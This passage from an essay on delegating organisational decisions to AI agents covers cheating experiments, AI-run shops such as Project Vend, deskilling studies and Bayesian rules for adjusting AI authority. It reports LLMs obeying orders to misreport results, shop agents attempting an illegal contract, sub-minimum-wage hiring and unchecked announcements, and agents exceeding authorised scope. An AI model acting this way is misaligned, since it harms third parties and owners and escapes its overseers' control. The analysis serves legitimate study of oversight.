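The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both AI and human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't clearly ask for more of it from AI agents than from human ones. The 975 human agents earned money for following their instructions, but many who were asked to cheat reported honestly instead. When the instructions asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 percent.

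A tax version of the experiment gave a similar result. People earned money on a sorting task and then had to declare their earnings, with 35 percent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents followed between 25 and 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully. AI agents followed about 60 percent in the tax task and about 95 percent in the die task.

For the principal, the AI system is the better agent because it does what she asks more reliably, and under the Ally Principle she should give it more freedom. The harm is to others, such as the charity that loses its donation. In the standard models, a human agent's disagreement with the principal is a problem, but here it protects other people. An organisation that replaces its clerks with obedient software loses an unwritten check on its managers.

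Before AI existed, principals already sought out agents who would act selfishly for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose the agents who would give away least. A principal who uses human agents has to find someone willing to do this. But the same paper found that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative in a game where a group faces a shared risk.

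Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the AI agents' instructions. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the user's message, explicitly prohibited misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective on the three newer models. A firm would therefore have to foresee each kind of cheating and ban it by name, which brings back the problem of the incomplete contract.

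The models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the honest option under every kind of pressure in *Behavioural feasible set*, although that study asked them for advice and didn't order them to lie. If newer models refuse dishonest orders, it is because of the same developer training that makes them resist some of a firm's legitimate wishes, so a firm can't easily have an AI agent that always follows its priorities and also stops its managers from cheating.

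### Businesses run by AI

A shop is a good test of whether an AI system looks after a principal's interests, because the result can be measured in money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler.

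The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the AI agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods. One customer pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic's employees made little sense when they were 99 percent of the shop's customers. The AI agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

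If a human shopkeeper did this, the owner would suspect her of helping her friends or taking bribes. The AI agent gained nothing. Its instructions called it the owner of the business and told it to make a profit. In economic theory, an owner takes care because she keeps what the business earns, but the AI agent had no stake in the earnings.

The most likely explanation is how the developer trained the model. In *Project Vend* (2025), which covers a second phase with newer models, Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, so that they behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. This resembles the clerk who overpays suppliers to avoid arguments. But her bias was constant, so the firm could allow for it, whereas the AI agent's generosity depended on how hard customers pushed, which a firm can't correct by subtracting a fixed amount.

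In the second phase, the AI agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. The setup changed in several ways at once, and customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

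The shop was a hybrid by the definitions used here, because people still had to step in. A member of staff stopped the AI agents from signing a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, one AI agent tried to recruit an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that a member of staff had become chief executive after a vote that it hadn't checked, and the project's organisers had to reverse this. It couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a person saw each one first.

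Andon Labs went further in 2026 by signing a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handing the space to an AI agent called Luna, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The shop opened on 10 April with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports. Luna decides what to sell and at what price, and it ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

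*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) describes Luna as having complete control while the founders sit back and observe. Luna does control the daily decisions, but Andon Labs signed the lease. The company also formally employs the two workers, according to *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (Shopifreaks, 2026). Luna therefore has a great deal of real authority, while the company keeps the legal responsibility.

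The shop's financial results are unclear. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports revenue of $2,000 to date, which is less than two full-time workers would earn in three weeks even at $10 an hour. It also quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying that Luna can do each task but that making a profit may need something more strategic. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, mentions a profit, which is hard to reconcile with that revenue.

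Staff at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm do much of the work of correcting an AI agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

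These businesses are demonstrations by a company that studies autonomous AI, and news coverage brings in customers whom an ordinary shop wouldn't get. None of them was compared with a similar shop run by a human manager. They are still useful evidence of the kind of mistake to expect. Nobody benefits from surplus candles or eggs that the kitchen can't cook, so a theory of agents who put themselves first doesn't explain these orders. They look like failures of knowledge. Even with a better incentive, Mona wouldn't have known that the café had no stove.

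### Effort, rewards and limits

In the first phase of Project Vend, an AI agent quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, which can look like laziness. A clerk might skip the research to save effort, and the firm would have to give her an incentive to do it. The AI agent seems to have needed only an instruction to do the research and better tools. This fits the assumption by Athey and colleagues that effort is no burden to an AI system. The evidence is weak, because Anthropic wasn't testing for effort and also changed the model. *Teaming Up with AI* points to cases in which AI agents do appear to hold back effort.

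How an AI system responds to rewards depends on when it receives them. During training, rewards shape its behaviour, and the boat that went round in circles responded to them more narrowly than an employee would. After training, a firm can't motivate the model with a bonus, but it can put a target in the instructions.

Anthropic tried something close to this in the second phase of Project Vend. It gave the shopkeeping agent a manager, a second AI agent that set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Each of these costs the shop more than a discount because the shop gives up the whole price. The manager also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the business may have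 started to make money despite the manager.

Pressure on one measure moved the generosity elsewhere, which resembles the pattern Holmström and Milgrom described. With people, this usually happens because the agent wants the reward. Here, both AI agents ran on the same underlying model and had the same tendency to please customers, so the manager shared the weakness it was meant to correct. A human manager with the same targets might have done better, but Anthropic didn't test one.

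Limits are the theory's other main tool, and Holmström's model assumes that the agent stays within them. In 2026, AI agents at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, exceeded the scope that their developers had authorised. This doesn't prove that the systems had interests of their own, because an agent pursuing a badly stated objective can also exceed its limits. In either case, a firm is better protected if its bank enforces the AI agent's spending limit than if the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow.

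## What delegation does to an organisation's skills and knowledge over time

A firm that lets an AI system handle its invoices also determines how much practice its clerks get. The Athey–Bryan–Gans model and the selective-automation rule take the clerk's ability as given and identify the best arrangement for one decision. They don't cover the following years, when the firm may need someone to take over from the system or notice that it has gone wrong. A clerk who has become less careful because AI is also checking can be careful again the next day, but she can't use a skill she has lost or never learned.

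### The cost of keeping people in practice

Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices a year. The AI system gets 95 percent of them right and the clerks get 80 percent right. If the clerks handle 1,500 invoices to stay in practice, the firm makes 225 more mistakes this year than if the AI system handled them all. In a one-period model, only those mistakes count, so the best choice is to give the clerks no invoices.

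Suppose the system will be out of action for about five weeks next year, during which 1,000 invoices arrive. Clerks who have kept in practice still get 80 percent right, while clerks who haven't get 50 percent right. The practice therefore prevents 300 mistakes, which makes it worthwhile. If the system is out of action for only half as long, practice prevents 150 mistakes, which isn't enough to justify it.

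*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) analyses this trade-off in a two-period model. The model separates an AI system's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). When workers can't change employers, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and the firm needs them only as a fallback. When workers can leave and firms can't compete on pay, a firm also attracts staff by offering jobs that build skills. It may then give the most practice to its more skilled workers, because extra skill is worth more to them at other firms.

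Managers may not foresee the loss of skills. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses the "augmentation trap" of Caosun and Aral, in which a worker ends up worse off over her career than she would have been without AI. This can happen when whoever decides how much to use AI plans less far ahead than the worker, or ignores what her skills are worth to her. The paper extends the argument to whole organisations. In its model, output and savings on wages rise whether or not the firm is still training people to replace its senior staff, so a manager can't detect the problem from either figure. She would need another measure, such as how much time senior staff spend on work the AI system can't do.

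### How an organisation gets stuck in a poor routine

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, argue that replacing people with machine learning may leave an organisation with fewer routines and less understanding of why they work. People who deal with a problem directly try different approaches and ask what the work is for, so the organisation builds up several ways of doing the same job, whereas machine learning finds patterns in past data. Having fewer routines and less understanding of them worsens the *myopia of learning*, the tendency to favour what has worked recently over what might work better later or elsewhere.

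For fuel surcharges, it could happen like this:

1. Five clerks dispute surcharges in different ways. Some phone the supplier and others send a formal letter.
2. The firm trains an AI system on their records, and the system adopts the method with the better results, which happens to be letters.
3. The system sends a letter every time, so the firm gets no new results from phoning.
4. The clerks move to other work, and the firm loses their knowledge of why phoning worked with some suppliers.
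5. The firm retrains the system on recent data, which contain only letters, and the system keeps sending them.

Suppose phoning suppliers succeeds 60 percent of the time and letters 50 percent, and each of five clerks has tried each method 20 times. Each clerk has about a one in five chance of having had more success with letters. If a system pools all five records, the chance that letters look better falls to about one in fifteen, so the system is more likely than a single clerk to choose the right method at the start. But if it chooses letters, every supplier gets a letter and nobody discovers the mistake. The chance that all five clerks had more success with letters is less than one in 2,000, so if they chose for themselves, someone would almost certainly still be phoning, and the others could copy her.

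This theoretical argument predates the wide use of language models. An AI agent might suggest a method that no clerk had tried, and a firm can program a system to use the less favoured method now and then, which a busy clerk might refuse to do. So delegation doesn't have to narrow an organisation's routines, but a firm that wants variety may have to deliberately give something up to get it.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

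The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

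A comparison like this can mislead because the two periods had different patients. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35 percent of patients over 60 and 15 percent of younger ones. If the share of patients over 60 dropped from 67 to 37 percent, the detection rate would fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent even if no doctor's skill changed. A shift that large probably didn't occur, and detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But smaller differences between patients, or between seasons, could explain part of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, and that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

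A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
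| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors also had on average 17 more months in the study by the last phase, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

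The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If a hospital's AI system failed for an afternoon, its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, and the hospital could not wait for their skills to recover.

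### Loss and learning in office tasks

Experiments on desk work can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, but most last hours or days. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That half didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 17 percentage points lower than the other half on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The quiz tested whether they could read code, find errors and understand the concepts, which are the skills they would need to check an AI system's work.

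Programmers who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent and took two and a half minutes longer on the tasks. These groups were very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who preferred to ask questions.

In randomised trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people also did worse on their own after getting help from AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the trials had 1,222 participants and the loss was about 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user at roughly the 34th percentile of people who hadn't used it. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI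 Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after access to AI. Scores with AI overstated how well people later did alone, so a firm can't judge its staff's own ability from work they do with AI.

Some experiments found that using AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit of AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it, with no sign of harm. The follow-up came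 straight after the task, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit lasted.

In most of these experiments, people learned when they did some of the thinking themselves. For a firm, this suggests that a hybrid arrangement can build skill if the AI system explains or gives hints. An AI-only arrangement gives the clerk no practice, and none of these experiments tested what years of that would do. There is less evidence from workplaces. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) cites a study that surveyed office workers twice and linked heavier use of AI to dependence, and dependence to a feeling of losing skills. The study did not measure whether the workers had actually lost skills.

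Firms have several ways to keep staff in practice. According to Singh and colleagues, they can require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before getting access to it, and to commit to their own judgement before seeing the system's. The oil company Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI.

### The results that a firm stops seeing

When clerks decide, the firm has a record of their choices. Once an AI system decides, the firm no longer learns what the clerks would have chosen, so it can't tell whether they would now do better. It also doesn't see what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. Research on bail could partly overcome this problem because some judges were stricter than others, but a single AI system that treats similar cases alike removes those differences.

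Keeping a person in charge doesn't fully solve the problem. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study someone who supervises a machine that makes high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, she may never learn which of them was right. She wants to do her best for each patient, so she won't order a biopsy just to test the machine. As ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains, a doctor who keeps overruling a good machine may therefore do so because her work never shows her that it is better, rather than because she distrusts machines in general.

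A bank can get the missing information, at a cost, by lending to some of the applicants its AI system rejects. Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €6,000 on each default. The system rejects 2,000 self-employed applicants a year because it predicts that 20 percent of them would default, so the bank would lose an average of €400 per loan. But the system was trained on loans made during a recession, and the bank thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true default rate is now 8 percent. At that rate, each loan would earn an average of €440.

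The bank lends to 100 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, at an expected loss of €19,000. If 12 or fewer of them default, it starts lending to the whole group. If the true default rate is 8 percent, the bank has a 94 percent chance of correctly making this change. If the true rate is 20 percent, it has only about a 2.5 percent chance of making the change by mistake. After allowing for both kinds of error, the test is worth about €190,000 on average in the first year of the new policy, ten times what it costs. Without these loans, the bank would have no repayment records for these applicants and would go on rejecting them.

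Exceptions have to be chosen at random from the rejected applicants. If a loan officer picks the 100 most promising, the bank learns how good her picks are and little about the rest. Random exceptions are cheaper in hiring, where a firm can interview a few rejected applicants before deciding whether to hire them. They are much harder to justify when a mistake hurts someone else, as when a court releases a dangerous defendant. Even a bank should consider the harm to borrowers it expects to default.

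The bank could also have loan officers judge a random sample of applications without seeing the system's answer. This would keep the officers in practice and show what they would have decided, but it wouldn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

### Changing authority as evidence arrives

With such records, a firm can adjust the AI system's authority instead of fixing it once. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a method based on Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. In his model, the organisation acts on a weighted average:

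decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × recommendation of an existing, tested process

The weight α is the AI system's authority. If the system recommends putting 80 percent of a fund into shares, the existing process recommends 40 percent, and α is 0.25, the fund puts 50 percent into shares.

The weight should fall when acting on the AI system's advice becomes riskier. Dixon measures this risk by multiplying the organisation's uncertainty about its situation, one plus a measure of how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and the loss it expects. Suppose a fund has steadily put the chance of a crisis at 10 percent, and a crisis would cost it €10 million. The measure is then about 0.5, but it rises to about 7.6 if news raises the chance to 50 percent. The method also takes into account the expected benefit of the advice, the cost of intervening, and later decisions. It doesn't raise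 the weight just because the AI system reports more confidence.

Dixon's probabilities describe the state of the market, and a separate measure tracks how reliable the AI system has been. A manufacturer that is mainly unsure how often its invoice system makes mistakes can apply the same Bayesian principle directly to the system's error rate. Suppose its initial belief carries the same weight as 40 audited decisions, 2 of them wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 5 percent (a Beta(2, 38) distribution). Its clerks have an error rate of 4 percent, and the firm lets the system pay invoices alone only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the system's rate is lower. The firm then audits 200 randomly chosen decisions and adds the results to the original counts.

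| Evidence | Estimated error rate | Chance that it is below 4% | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 2/40 = 5% | 47% | A clerk approves each payment |
| 4 errors in 200 | 6/240 = 2.5% | 92% | The AI system alone |
| 10 errors in 200 | 12/240 = 5% | 25% | A clerk approves each payment |

The calculation assumes that the auditor finds every error. Suppose the 200 decisions contain 8 errors, but the auditor is out of practice and finds only 4. The firm calculates a 92 percent chance and lets the system decide alone. If it had known about all 8, the chance would have been 49 percent and the clerks would have kept their authority. The firm would be giving the system more authority because its staff had become worse at catching mistakes, and they would then get even less practice. It could guard against this by planting errors in the audit and counting how many the auditor finds.

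### Tests of the method, and new versions of the AI

Dixon tested his method in simulated markets. The table shows average annual growth over 500 simulations for each kind of AI system.

| AI system | Existing process | AI alone | Adjusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

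The method avoids most of the damage from a bad system but gives up much of the gain from a good one. Dixon compared it with five simpler rules, and it performed best for three of four kinds of AI system. However, he scored all the rules by the objective that his method is designed to maximise, which gives it an advantage.

Dixon has also tested the method outside simulation, by replaying it on past market data with stored AI outputs that he had made better or worse. As the measured quality of the AI evidence rose, the system's authority increased from 26 to 76 percent, as intended, but the fund's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to risk) fell from 1.54 to −0.08. He leaves tests on AI systems in continuous use to future work, so it is unknown how the method would perform in a working organisation.

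He also gives no rule for replacing the AI system with a new version. The manufacturer's 240 audited decisions describe the old version, and the new one may make different mistakes. Discarding those decisions would waste evidence if the versions are similar, but counting them in full would mean assuming that nothing has changed. One compromise is to give them, say, a sixth of their weight. The estimated error rate stays at 2.5 percent, but with the equivalent of only 40 decisions behind it, the chance that the true rate is below 4 percent drops from 92 to 80 percent. The clerks therefore go back to approving payments. If the next 18 audited decisions are all correct, the chance rises above 90 percent and the system can decide alone again.

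A firm has to judge what fraction to use, and should choose a smaller one if it expects large changes. Before the new version pays anyone, the firm can also test it on old invoices whose right answers it already knows. This works for checking a price against a contract, but less well for an AI agent that negotiates, because old records don't show how a supplier would have replied to the agent's letters.
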